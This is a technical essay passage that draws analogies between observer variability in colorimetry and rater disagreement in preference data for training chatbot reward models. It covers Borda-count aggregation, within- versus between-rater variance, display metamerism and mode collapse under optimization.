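The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Only the averages have to match, so the model can be badly wrong about a particular pair.

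*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the result with five people choosing a favorite color. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest Borda count, although three of the five put blue first. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the comparisons scores red 0.31 above blue, and so predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when the true figure is 40%.

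The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited votes, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score, with a small penalty on large scores. The uniform choice of pairs matters a great deal, because a response's average win rate depends on which opponents it meets. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups of raters, one of which values three responses at 6, 1 and 4 and the other at 3, 9 and 4. The first two responses appear equally often in the data. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% moves the top rank from the second response to the first, even though no rater's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues note that a chatbot can cause a similar effect by generating many paraphrases of one answer. Color matching does not have this problem, because an observer's match at 530 nm does not depend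 on how often the experimenter tests 600 nm.

The final condition fails in practice because a network must score all responses with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues discuss a proof that a reward model with a simple linear structure can rank a response below another that every rater likes less. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explains that when the size of the parameters is limited, training uses most of the allowed size to fit the most common comparisons and those between very dissimilar responses. The proof shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur in large networks.

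Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by mean utility if individuals' deviations from the mean are independent and have the same distribution for every response, with a mild condition on its shape. The difference between two such deviations is symmetric around zero, so strong feelings are equally likely on either side. The 60/40 example lacks this symmetry because the smaller group has the stronger preference.

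### An unstated voting rule

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. In its terms, a developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model to many people's votes has held an election under the Borda rule, usually without saying so. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) claims more generally that every method of learning from preferences defines a rule for collective decisions and that none is neutral about values.

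Steps that look like data cleaning can change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the color example, red wins when a developer trains on all the votes. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it wins if the developer first reduces each pair to a majority label.

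The choice of rule affects whose needs a chatbot meets. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some students never learn about aid that could help them afford college.

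*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much utility could be lost in the worst case by choosing the Borda winner, for raters whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. The loss depends on how reliably people vote for what they prefer. If a rater chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 with a probability of 99.3%, the paper's formula implies that the best response has at most 6.4 times the average utility of the Borda winner. Part of this loss comes from asking for votes at all, because no rule that sees only one comparison from each rater can guarantee a ratio below about 2.5 when there are many responses. The guarantee for Borda no longer holds when training must keep the chatbot close to its original behavior, as developers usually require. The worst-case loss can then grow exponentially with the reliability of the votes.

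### The case for counting votes

A developer could know all of this and still prefer a rule that leans toward the majority, because such a rule limits how much any one person can influence the result. In the 60/40 example, multiplying the minority's intensity by ten barely changed the score, whereas under mean utility it would have outweighed everyone else's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who criticize Borda in the Pell Grant case, warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If developers averaged reported intensities, raters could gain influence by exaggerating. Raters still have an incentive to vote dishonestly under Borda, but each dishonest vote counts only once.

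Borda also tends to favor broadly acceptable responses. Halpern and colleagues describe its winner as a compromise that no group strongly opposes, rather than a response with passionate supporters and opponents. A compromise can win only if it is among the options. When the only choices are A and B, as in the 60/40 example, A wins even though 40% of raters strongly object.

The compromise may also be bland. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups judging summaries. One strongly favors long summaries, one strongly favors short ones, and the third slightly prefers a medium length. The medium summary comes first, with about 50.3% of the votes against either alternative, although its mean utility is only 1, compared with 1.33 for each of the others. Whether that is a fault depends on the product, since a company that must give everybody the same summary might reasonably choose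 the medium one.

Developers who want strict majority rule can train on majority labels or change how much each comparison counts in the loss. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that suitable weights can make a Bradley–Terry model respect both unanimous preferences and consistent majorities.

Whether majority rule is defensible depends on who gets to vote. A reward model's votes come from whichever raters remain after the vendor's recruitment, the screening tests and the removal of outlying grades, rather than from a register of voters as in an election. A majority of experienced programmers is a reasonable authority on whether code is good, but most of an admissions company's customers will never need a Pell Grant, so their majority vote is a poor guide to whether to mention it.

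## Separating a rater's inconsistency from real differences between raters

A split vote alone is not enough to tell whether raters have opposite tastes or are unsure. The difference matters to a developer because two versions of a chatbot could serve groups with opposite tastes better than one, but would not help people who are unsure. Color scientists have the same difficulty when observers turn dials to match a color. If two observers use different amounts of red, their eyes may differ, or one of them may have turned the dial a little further than usual.

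### Bias and error in a color match

Nimeroff, Rosenblatt and Dannemiller (1961), in *Variability of Spectral Tristimulus Values*, split each observer's setting into three parts. If R_i is the amount of the red primary that observer i uses to match a given wavelength, then:

R_i = R + b_i + ε_i

R is the average amount for everyone with normal color vision. The observer's bias, b_i, is the observer's own long-run average minus R. The error, ε_i, is this particular setting minus the observer's long-run average. Suppose R is 1.00, and an observer who averages 1.12 sets 1.10 today. The bias is 0.12 and the error is −0.02, but we can calculate only their sum, 0.10, from the single setting.

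An observer with dense yellow pigment over the retina sets unusual amounts of the primary lights because those amounts produce a match for that observer's eyes, so a bias in this sense isn't a mistake.

Errors average to zero over many settings. Nimeroff and colleagues also assumed that errors are independent of biases, in which case the variances add up:

total variance = between-observer variance + within-observer variance

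The between-observer variance is the average of b_i² across people, and the within-observer variance is the average of ε_i² across one person's repeated settings. Averaging 100 of one person's settings cuts the standard deviation of the error to a tenth but leaves that person's bias unchanged. A laboratory therefore has to measure more people to get the population mean right.

### How much the observers varied

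The model needs results for individuals. According to Nimeroff and colleagues, the individual data behind the 1931 observer had been lost, so they used two newer sets of matches made in a field 10° wide. Stiles and Burch had measured 53 people for one set, and Speranskaya had measured 27 for the other. The CIE was about to combine the two sets into its 1964 observer.

For the red primary, the standard deviation across people was roughly 10–20% of the mean in both sets. This similarity suggests that most of the spread came from the observers rather than from either laboratory's equipment. The sets agreed less on the blue primary at long wavelengths, probably because Stiles had switched from a green primary to a yellow one for those matches.

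These figures describe the total variation, bias and error together. The estimate of error alone came from two observers, one of whom repeated the measurements four times and the other five. Nimeroff and colleagues divided the between-observer standard deviation by the within-observer one at each wavelength from 400 to 700 nm, and the geometric mean of the ratios was 5.7. Squaring it gives a ratio of variances of about 32.5, so error accounts for 1/33.5 of the total, or 3%. Nearly all the variation in color matching therefore seems to come from lasting differences between people.

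The 3% is a rough average. The ratio ranged from 2.0, which would make error 20% of the variance, to 30.9, which would make it 0.1%. More than 80% of the values were within a factor of two of 5.7. Two observers are also too few to show how consistent people are in general. Nimeroff and colleagues wrote that a satisfactory estimate requires repeats by many observers, if not all of them.

Their table of within-observer variances therefore contains less information than it appears to, because they calculated it by dividing the total variance at every wavelength by 32.5. At 500 nm, for example, the function ȳ has a mean of 0.461 and a standard deviation of 0.036 across people. The table implies a standard deviation of 0.006 for one person's repeats, which is just 0.036 divided by 5.7, the square root of 32.5.

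Almost sixty years later, da Fonseca and Samengo calculated how much one person's matches should vary because photons arrive at the cones at random. They lacked the detailed data on repeated matches needed to test the result. Still, their calculation suggests that error and bias differ in pattern as well as size. It predicts that an observer who happens to set one primary too high will tend to set the others too low, which would make the correlation between the amounts of red and blue negative. Across the people in the Stiles–Burch data, however, that correlation was positive or close to zero at every wavelength.

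### Whether two groups belong together

Estimating the spread within a population requires first deciding who belongs to it. Stiles and Burch measured 24 of their observers with a blue primary of 445.4 nm and the other 29 with one of 470.6 nm, then converted both sets to a common primary. If the conversion works, the two groups' averages should differ only because the groups contain different people.

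Nimeroff and colleagues checked this with Hotelling's T² test, which compares the red, green and blue averages of two groups all at once. For a single quantity, it reduces to:

T² = [N₁N₂/(N₁ + N₂)] × (difference between the group means)² / (variance among people in the same group)

With groups of 24 and 29, the first factor is 13.1. A gap of half a standard deviation between the groups gives a T² of 3.3, which could plausibly be due to chance, while a gap of a whole standard deviation gives 13.1, which is almost certainly too large to be chance.

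The groups differed significantly over most of the spectrum, but not between 470 and 580 nm. Nimeroff and colleagues suggested that Stiles and Burch might have made an error in the conversion, or that matches might depend on the choice of primaries in a way that no conversion can correct. The second would be much more serious, because colorimetry relies on such conversions. Nimeroff and colleagues also noted that they had ignored correlations between wavelengths, which could partly explain why the difference appeared consistent.

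They nevertheless judged the differences to be "in practical terms small", and the CIE averaged both groups with Speranskaya's. This is a reasonable way to estimate the mean if the gap is smaller than any difference users care about. But pooling makes the variance misleading, because some of the apparent variation between people comes from the apparatus.

Developers make the same decision when they combine votes from two vendors. With thousands of votes, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Suppose 60% of one vendor's 10,000 votes favor the longer response, compared with 58% of another's 10,000 votes on similar pairs. If the votes are independent, the gap is 2.9 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Yet reward models trained separately on the two sets would score the longer response above the shorter one by margins that differ by only 0.08.

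A small sample can also hide a real division between observers. Earlier studies of seven and ten observers had found hints that people with normal color vision fall into two clusters. Nimeroff and colleagues found no clusters among the 53 Stiles–Burch observers, but their analysis was limited and they thought more data might reveal some. In that case, they wrote, colorimetry might need two standard observers.

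### Three pools with the same votes

The 1961 model also works for votes if a vote for response A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1. A rater who picks A 60% of the time has a long-run average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and each vote is that average plus an error. The errors are much larger than in color matching because a single vote can only be +1 or −1.

Two pools of raters can both split 60/40 in favor of A on the same pair for different reasons. In the firm pool, 60% of raters always choose A and 40% always choose B. In the unsure pool, every rater chooses A 60% of the time. Two different raters disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) in both pools. The pools differ only when the same person judges the pair twice. A rater's two answers then differ 48% of the time in the unsure pool and never in the firm pool.

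Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved the general rule. If D_different is the chance that two raters disagree, D_same is the chance that one rater's two answers disagree, and τ is the variance of raters' long-run averages, then:

D_different − D_same = τ/2

If votes are coded as +1 and −1, two votes disagree exactly when their product is −1, so the chance of disagreement is (1 − average product)/2. For two different raters, the average product is μ², where μ is the average vote of the whole pool. For one rater answering twice, the average product is the square of that rater's long-run average. Averaged across the pool, this square is μ² + τ, where τ is the variance of the raters' long-run averages. The chance of disagreement is therefore τ/2 higher for two different raters than for one rater answering twice.

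In the terms of the 1961 model, D_different is half the total variance, D_same is half the within-rater variance, and the gap between them is half the between-rater variance. The rule also covers mixed cases. Suppose 60% of raters choose A nine times out of ten, and the other 40% choose it 15% of the time. Their pooled choices again split 60/40, but the variance is now divided almost evenly between the within-rater and between-rater parts.

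| Pool | Two raters disagree | One rater's repeats disagree | Between-rater share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Unsure | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Mixed | 48% | 21% | 56% |

A developer who collects one anonymous vote per rater sees the same 60/40 split in all three pools, and a reward model fitted to any of them scores A higher by 0.41. Saravanan and colleagues proved that no analysis of such votes can distinguish the pools, however many votes there are. Repeat votes by the same rater make the between-rater variance identifiable.

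The proof treats each pair of responses separately. A developer who knows which votes came from the same person could look for patterns across pairs, such as a rater who always picks the shorter response. Such a pattern would be evidence of a stable preference, but only if the pairs are similar enough to serve as repeats of one another.

Repeated ratings cannot show whether a rater had any preference to begin with. Many interfaces, including NVIDIA's grading scale, make raters choose a side, so someone who finds two responses equally good may pick at random each time. Their ratings then look just like those of someone who is torn between the two. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting raters abstain or declare a tie reveals how common this is. Distinguishing lasting disagreement, indecision and indifference requires both repeated ratings and abstentions.

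The test used simulated pairs that each called for one of three actions: averaging out noise, personalizing the chatbot, or asking raters for more information. Even with 512 ordinary votes per pair, choosing an action from those votes alone was little better than guessing. The choice became reliable when up to 64 repeats and 64 votes with an option to abstain were added. Real raters may not satisfy the assumptions of the proof, as the simulated raters did.

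One such assumption is that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first, except that both reflect the rater's underlying taste. People who remember what they chose may choose it again to appear consistent, which would make unsure raters look sure of their preferences. Saravanan and colleagues also warn that a lasting difference between raters may not reflect different values. Two raters may disagree every time because they interpret the instructions differently.

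### Raters who see similar items twice

Few preference datasets include deliberate repeats. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental ones in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets that use 100-point scales instead of votes. In PRISM, people score chatbots' responses to their own messages. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

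Only 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM were true repeats, with the same prompt, response and chatbot. In about half, the prompt was the same but the responses were not identical, so a rater might have had good reason to score them differently. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues apply the same similarity threshold to a far larger set of 43,933 PRISM pairs and report an inconsistency rate of 55%. They do not explain the discrepancy, but many of the extra pairs may be different chatbots' answers to the same prompt.

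The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the prompts equivalent in three pairs. In the other four, they considered one prompt more harmful, so raters should have scored the two differently. By the classification in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" were cases where a rater's scores differed in the expected direction by more than 15 points.

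The equivalent pairs are better evidence. Of 281 pairs of scores, 29% differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 5% of pairs for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, and in 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater scored the reactor requests 100 and 0. The average rating also fell from 80 to 65 between the two wordings, so the wording moved many raters in the same direction, and adding raters would not remove that effect.

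The 44 true repeats in PRISM include only cases where a person's scores for the same reply differed by 15 points or more, so they cannot provide a rate of inconsistency. In one case, a person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", a survey research term for answers that people give without having an opinion. They classified another 14 as preferences that raters construct on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These labels depend mainly on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

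### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the majority's verdict. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much random selections of that rater's scores varied. Raters with below-average variation gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the others. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's harmful-or-not verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

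This measure doesn't use repeats either, and a rater who distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones on the same theme will also have scores that vary widely. In simulated panels of five, choosing only low-inconsistency raters flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and choosing only high-inconsistency raters flipped it on 11. These results show that the choice of raters matters for borderline prompts, but they are weaker evidence that the people Ghafouri and colleagues would remove are the unreliable ones. Gibson and Tyndall tested reliability more directly, by checking whether observers could repeat their own results.

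Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistency skews toward lower harm ratings, so averaging many votes does not cancel it out as it would ordinary noise. This argument depends on the theme-based measure, although the reactor example supports the same point without it. They also argue against inattention as the explanation, because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content.

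More complex statistical models could give each rater and each item its own noise level. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this but argue that a noisy preference and a missing one need different treatment, since only the first contains information about what someone values. They concede that no one knows how common the problem is in other datasets, or whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also say human preference data may become less important as developers train more on answers they can check automatically.

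A modest number of repeats would be affordable. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. To measure individual consistency, they recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person. In NVIDIA's latest dataset, which kept about 19 judgments per rater, that many repeats would nearly double the work. One repeat from each of its 6,400 raters would add only about 5% and would be enough to estimate the average within-rater variance across the pool.

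### Errors by whose standard

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset with a planned second round. Four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and explained their choices. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written them.

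Chew and colleagues fitted mixed-effects models, which estimate how much of the variation in errors comes from the sentence pairs, the labelers and the labeling round. The results depended on how they defined an error. When an error meant departing from the consensus label, the variance was 0.55 between sentence pairs, 0.09 between labelers and 0.05 between the two rounds, which means some pairs were harder than others. When an error meant a label that the same labeler later rejected, the variance was 1.41 between labelers and almost zero between pairs.

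Labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, but labelers were less likely to reject their own labels on those items. The first result is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues used the labels to identify which items were ambiguous. The second suggests that people who disagreed about an ambiguous sentence often had reasons they still accepted two months later.

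In a third analysis, Chew and colleagues looked at whether each person accepted the others' labels. People differed greatly in how strictly they judged, and some pairs accepted each other's labels more often than other pairs did. Chew and colleagues conclude that lasting individual differences describe this task better than a single truth with noise around it. But with only four people, one unusual labeler could account for much of the variation. Chew and colleagues also note that a pair may agree because of similar training or a common shortcut rather than a common point of view.

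Nimeroff and colleagues defined bias as distance from the population's average, so they did not need a correct answer. This definition suits matters of taste, such as how long a summary should be. But on a factual question, such as whether code runs, a rater can be consistently wrong, and that consistency does not make the rater's vote more useful.

### Errors that raters share

The 1961 model assumes that a person's errors average to zero. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe how this assumption could fail. They use "state" to mean a rater's mood, attention and self-control while working, as opposed to lasting traits such as beliefs or background. If many raters work long shifts on distressing material, their judgments may all move in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, for example, that raters under strain may come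 to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation.

Suppose strain affects 20% of votes and, in those votes, raises the chance of choosing the validating response by 15 percentage points. If raters would otherwise split evenly, that response's overall share rises by 0.2 × 15, or 3 points, to 53%, and a reward model scores it 0.12 higher than the other response. Collecting ten times as many votes under the same conditions would give the same 53%.

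Training the chatbot can enlarge a gap of this size. In an idealized model, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favored response by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behavior. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Shared conditions also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If raters work in groups of n and the correlation between members of a group is ρ, the effective sample size is the number of raters divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The same correction would shrink the gap between the two vendors above from 2.9 standard errors to 0.6, which could easily be chance.

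These values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no preference data of their own, and most of the evidence on psychological strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing chatbot responses. They propose an audit to test their hypothesis. If they are right, votes should drift as a session goes on or as distressing prompts accumulate, and raters working under the same conditions should drift together. If votes stay stable after accounting for changes in topic, chatbot version and instructions, the hypothesis becomes less likely. The audit requires timestamps and works best with rater IDs, which published datasets don't always include.

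The timing of repeat judgments matters. If a tired rater judges a pair twice within an hour, the tiredness affects both answers and will look like a lasting difference from other raters. If the repeats were days or weeks apart, it would count as within-rater variance. Even color vision can drift over a few months, as it did for one of Gibson and Tyndall's observers.

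## Finding the cases where the average misleads

In the data that Nimeroff and colleagues analyzed, the amount of red light people needed to match a color varied by 10–20%. Yet for decades manufacturers specified paints, fabrics and film with a single average observer, and this worked well because most of these materials have broad, smooth spectra. The average became much less reliable when manufacturers began making displays that emit narrow bands of light, although people's eyes and the standard had not changed.

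### Why narrow bands expose differences

Suppose that two lights match for the standard observer. Let D(λ) be the difference between their spectra, and let δ(λ) be the difference between one person's color-matching function and the standard one. The standard function contributes nothing to this person's mismatch, because it gives the two lights equal tristimulus values. That leaves:

mismatch = ∫ D(λ) δ(λ) dλ

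Each of the three functions has its own such integral. If the lights have identical spectra, D is zero at every wavelength and the lights match for everyone. If the spectra differ but are broad and smooth, the integral adds up many small positive and negative terms that largely cancel. A laser emits practically a single wavelength, so nothing cancels the person's difference at that wavelength.

For example, suppose someone's color-matching function is 0.02 above the standard observer's at 600 nm and 0.02 below it at 620 nm. For a light with one unit of power at each wavelength, the differences cancel. For a laser with two units at 600 nm, this person's tristimulus value is 0.04 higher than the standard observer's.

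*Observer variability in metameric color matches using color reproduction media* shows roughly how well the average worked with older materials. Twenty people matched seven colors on prints and transparencies to a cathode-ray screen, and two people's matches differed by about 2.5 CIELAB units on average. (ΔE00 refines the CIELAB unit, so figures in the two units are only roughly comparable.) Making a printer much more accurate than that would be of little use, because its users would not agree on the improvement.

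Fairchild and Wyble (2007), in *Mean Observer Metamerism and the Selection of Display Primaries*, calculated the effect of narrower bands using the CIE's functions for average observers of various ages and visual field sizes. These averages differed by around 4 CIELAB units on displays with broad primaries and around 10 on displays with narrow ones. Individuals can disagree even more, especially about colors close to white.

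### Mismatched whites

Ko, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing the CIE colorimetric matching failure on wide color gamut displays*, put pairs of displays side by side in a dark room and asked people to adjust one until it matched the other. Their settings were off by an average of 1 ΔE00 when they matched an LCD with itself. When eight people matched white on a laser projector and an LCD, the whites that looked the same to them differed by an average of 18.5 ΔE00 for the standard observer.

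Most of this figure was an error that all eight people shared, although Korchagin and colleagues cite it as evidence of observer metamerism. The individual settings were on average only 4.4 ΔE00 from the group's mean. When the two displays had the same chromaticity for the standard observer, everyone saw the projector as greener than the LCD. The standard function therefore mispredicted the mean for this group, and the spread between people was a smaller, separate problem. The group was not very diverse, since only nine people took part in the matching experiments, eight of them women, with an average age of 28.

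Ko and colleagues concluded that the type of display has little effect on the spread, which was 3.2 ΔE00 for whites on two different LCDs. *Evaluating color consistency between the LCD display and varied wide color gamuts* used more data, 9,300 matches in all, and found greater disagreement over laser whites, which suggests that the type of display does matter. Disagreement for mini-LED screens fell between that for the laser projector and that for the LCDs. The range of colors a display could produce mattered much less than the spectra of its primaries.

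Measuring people individually removes some of the mismatch. In *An Experiment to Evaluate Observer Metamerism on Displays* (2024), ten people made matches on six displays. The average error was 2.7 ΔE00 with each person's own color-matching functions and 5.1 with the best of the CIE's functions.

### Displays that are equally accurate for the average

*Modeling Observer Variability and Metamerism Failure in Electronic Color Displays* (Long and Fairchild, 2014) simulated six displays reproducing 24 standard color patches in daylight. Five reproduced every patch exactly for the 1931 standard observer. For each display, Long and Fairchild calculated the average mismatch for each of eight modeled observers and recorded the largest. This largest average was about 2 CIELAB units for two ordinary projectors, 5.5 for a projector with three lasers, 11.6 for one with eight lasers, and 0.8 for a prototype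 with seven broader primaries.

The eight-laser projector did the worst, even though it had the most primaries. Long and Fairchild had chosen its wavelengths to cover as many visible colors as possible, and they suspect that observers happen to differ most at those wavelengths. The designers of the seven-primary prototype had chosen its spectra to limit disagreement among the same eight modeled observers used in this test, which gave it an advantage. But it also did much better for a separate set of 1,000 simulated people, with a largest mismatch of 6.3 units against 43.3 for the laser projector. *Observer Metamerism Models and Multiprimary Display Systems* (2016) later confirmed in tests with people that well-chosen primaries make colors look more consistent across observers.

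### One yellow made three ways

Korchagin and colleagues' instrument lets experimenters change the primaries from one color to the next. It filters a white laser beam into up to four bands, each 1.4 to 3.2 nm wide, at wavelengths they set electronically. The team calibrated 19 wavelengths, which give 969 possible sets of three primaries and 3,876 sets of four.

With three primaries, only one combination of intensities produces a given color for the standard observer. Adding a fourth gives four unknowns but still only three equations, so the experimenter can shift power among the primaries without changing the standard observer's tristimulus values. Each shift changes the spectrum, so it may change the color a particular person sees.

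To choose among these spectra, Korchagin and colleagues selected primaries using 75 of their 151 modeled people and tested the result on the other 76, who had the same distribution of ages. Testing on the first 75 would have made the primaries look better than they were, because they were chosen to suit those people. The table compares ΔE00 for one yellow on an ordinary LCD and at two settings of the instrument.

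| Source of the yellow | Error for the standard observer | Mean departure for individuals | Worst individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands chosen to limit disagreement | 0.08 | 0.64 | 1.91 |
| LCD screen | 0.03 | 1.22 | 4.60 |
| Bands chosen for fine control | 0.01 | 3.97 | 12.43 |

All three errors for the standard observer come from rounding in the devices' controls and are far too small to see. Ranking the three options by these errors would put them in exactly the wrong order. This is a coincidence, since it doesn't happen for all five colors in the study, but it illustrates that accuracy for the average doesn't show which option suits individuals.

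Disagreement can be reduced without making the standard observer's match any worse. For the yellow, the best set of wavelengths gave a mean departure of 0.92 with the software's default intensities. Adjusting only the intensities lowered the mean to 0.64 and the largest individual departure from 3.46 to 1.91. The main drawback was coarser control, as the smallest possible color change rose from 0.09 to 0.28 ΔE00, which is still below what people notice. Disagreement was harder to reduce for the green, where the largest individual departure was 7.3 ΔE00 even with the bands chosen to limit disagreement, the same as on the LCD.

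These results are calculations, and nobody has yet looked at the colors in an experiment. Korchagin and colleagues think the calculations underestimate the departures, because the modeled people vary less than real ones. The choice of primaries also depends on the population, since primaries chosen for other sets of observers gave results 0.6 to 1.6 ΔE00 worse for the modeled people.

### Two responses with the same mean

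An average rating can hide disagreement. Suppose raters grade two responses from 1 to 9. They all give the first a 5, while half give the second a 9 and half give it a 1. Both have a mean of 5, so a reward model that perfectly predicts the mean grade scores them equally.

A reward model trained on votes cannot distinguish the two responses either. The raters who gave the second response a 9 vote for it, and the others vote for the first. The vote splits 50/50, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both responses the same score. A developer who relies on the score has no reason to prefer either one, although the second would leave half the users very dissatisfied.

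Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, propose rules for choosing among responses that do distinguish such cases. The simplest subtracts a multiple k of the standard deviation from the mean. The standard deviations here are 0 and 4, so the first response gets 5 and the second gets 5 − 4k. Their main rule replaces the mean with:

value = −(1/b) · log(average of e^(−b · grade))

A larger b gives more weight to low grades. The first response's value is 5 for any b. The second response's value is 4.2 when b is 0.1 and 1.7 when b is 1, and it approaches that response's lowest grade as b increases.

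Zou and colleagues' rules need information about the spread, which a single score doesn't contain. Developers rarely have several people's ratings of a new response, so they estimate disagreement from how much a reward model's scores change under small perturbations. The rules also favor safe choices, which is sensible for medical advice, but a person who asks for a joke may prefer an even chance of a 9 to a certain 5.

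### What raters disagree about

The equal-mean pair is artificial, but raters often split over real responses. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found disagreement on 24% of the pairs in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, in addition to the 39% in MultiPref. It sorted the causes of disagreement in 100 contested pairs from each dataset into ten categories. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58), partly because one pair can have several causes.

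Response length was the most common cause of disagreement, in 38% of the contested pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. In one pair, the two responses to a question about whether to give a gold or silver necklace were 356 and 53 words long. Other frequent causes were formatting, taste in creative writing, and prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation. Refusals also caused many disagreements in MultiPref. In 20% of its contested pairs, both responses refused the request, and raters disagreed about which refusal was better.

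Mistakes in the responses, which some raters may have missed or considered less serious, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. From the researchers' reading of the responses, *Diverging Preferences* concludes that individual preferences influence more than 75% of disagreements. The raters did not judge the pairs a second time, so a disagreement could reflect either lasting tastes or indecision.

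### Confident scores on divided votes

*Diverging Preferences* also tested whether reward models distinguish contested pairs from the rest. It trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref, using either the majority's choice on each pair or every individual vote. It then calculated, on new pairs, the average probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Raters' judgments | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
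|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
| Raters disagreed | 80% | 66% |
| Raters strongly preferred opposite responses | 82% | 69% |

A model that reproduced vote shares would be less confident about the contested pairs. Majority labels remove the information needed to do this, so the result in the first column is not surprising. The second column is more troubling, because training on every vote should in theory recover the vote share. Instead, it made the model less confident about everything and no better at recognizing disagreement. One possible reason is that the network has to learn to predict votes on new pairs from only four votes per training pair, and it may be easier to learn which response usually wins than by how much.

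AI judges behaved similarly. A language model instructed to compare responses picked a winner in 74% of the contested MultiPref pairs and 73% of the high-agreement pairs.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how many out of ten users would prefer each response in 150 pairs. A reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates when the prompt had a single correct answer and 0.57 when it had several. Part of the gap arises because more of the prompts with several answers came from datasets the model had not trained on. On datasets it had trained on, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69. The estimates may also differ from how users would actually vote.

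Reward models have improved since 2024, so these results may not hold for current ones. But what the combined score measures when several responses to a prompt are acceptable is still an open question. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that earlier work has not addressed it.

### What optimization does to contested responses

The eight-laser projector is an example of how optimizing one quantity, in this case the range of colors, can accidentally increase disagreement. Training a chatbot to earn high scores from a reward model might do the same. There is good evidence that such training makes the chatbot's responses less varied, but very little on whether it makes them more contested.

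Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, analyzed the loss of variety, which researchers call mode collapse. Suppose that a share p of raters prefer response A to response B, and that the chatbot originally gives each equally often. After ideal training, with λ again the strength of the penalty for departing from the original behavior, the odds of A are:

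odds of A = (p/(1 − p))^(1/λ)

If 80% of raters prefer A and λ is 0.1, the odds are 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one, so the chatbot gives A 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even a 51% majority is enough for the chatbot to give A 98% of the time.

The experiments used direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on votes without a separate reward model but has the same ideal solution as training with one. When asked twice for a short story about a doctor and a relative, the trained chatbot named the doctor Amelia both times and gave her a sick father.

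Slocum and colleagues blame the form of the penalty, which uses one setting both to keep the chatbot close to its original behavior and to keep its responses varied. They propose a separate setting for variety, which can in theory make the chatbot give each response in proportion to its vote share. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the collapse comes from maximizing the average score. The two explanations are compatible, because without a penalty the chatbot would always give the highest-scoring response, and the penalty determines how close it comes to doing so.

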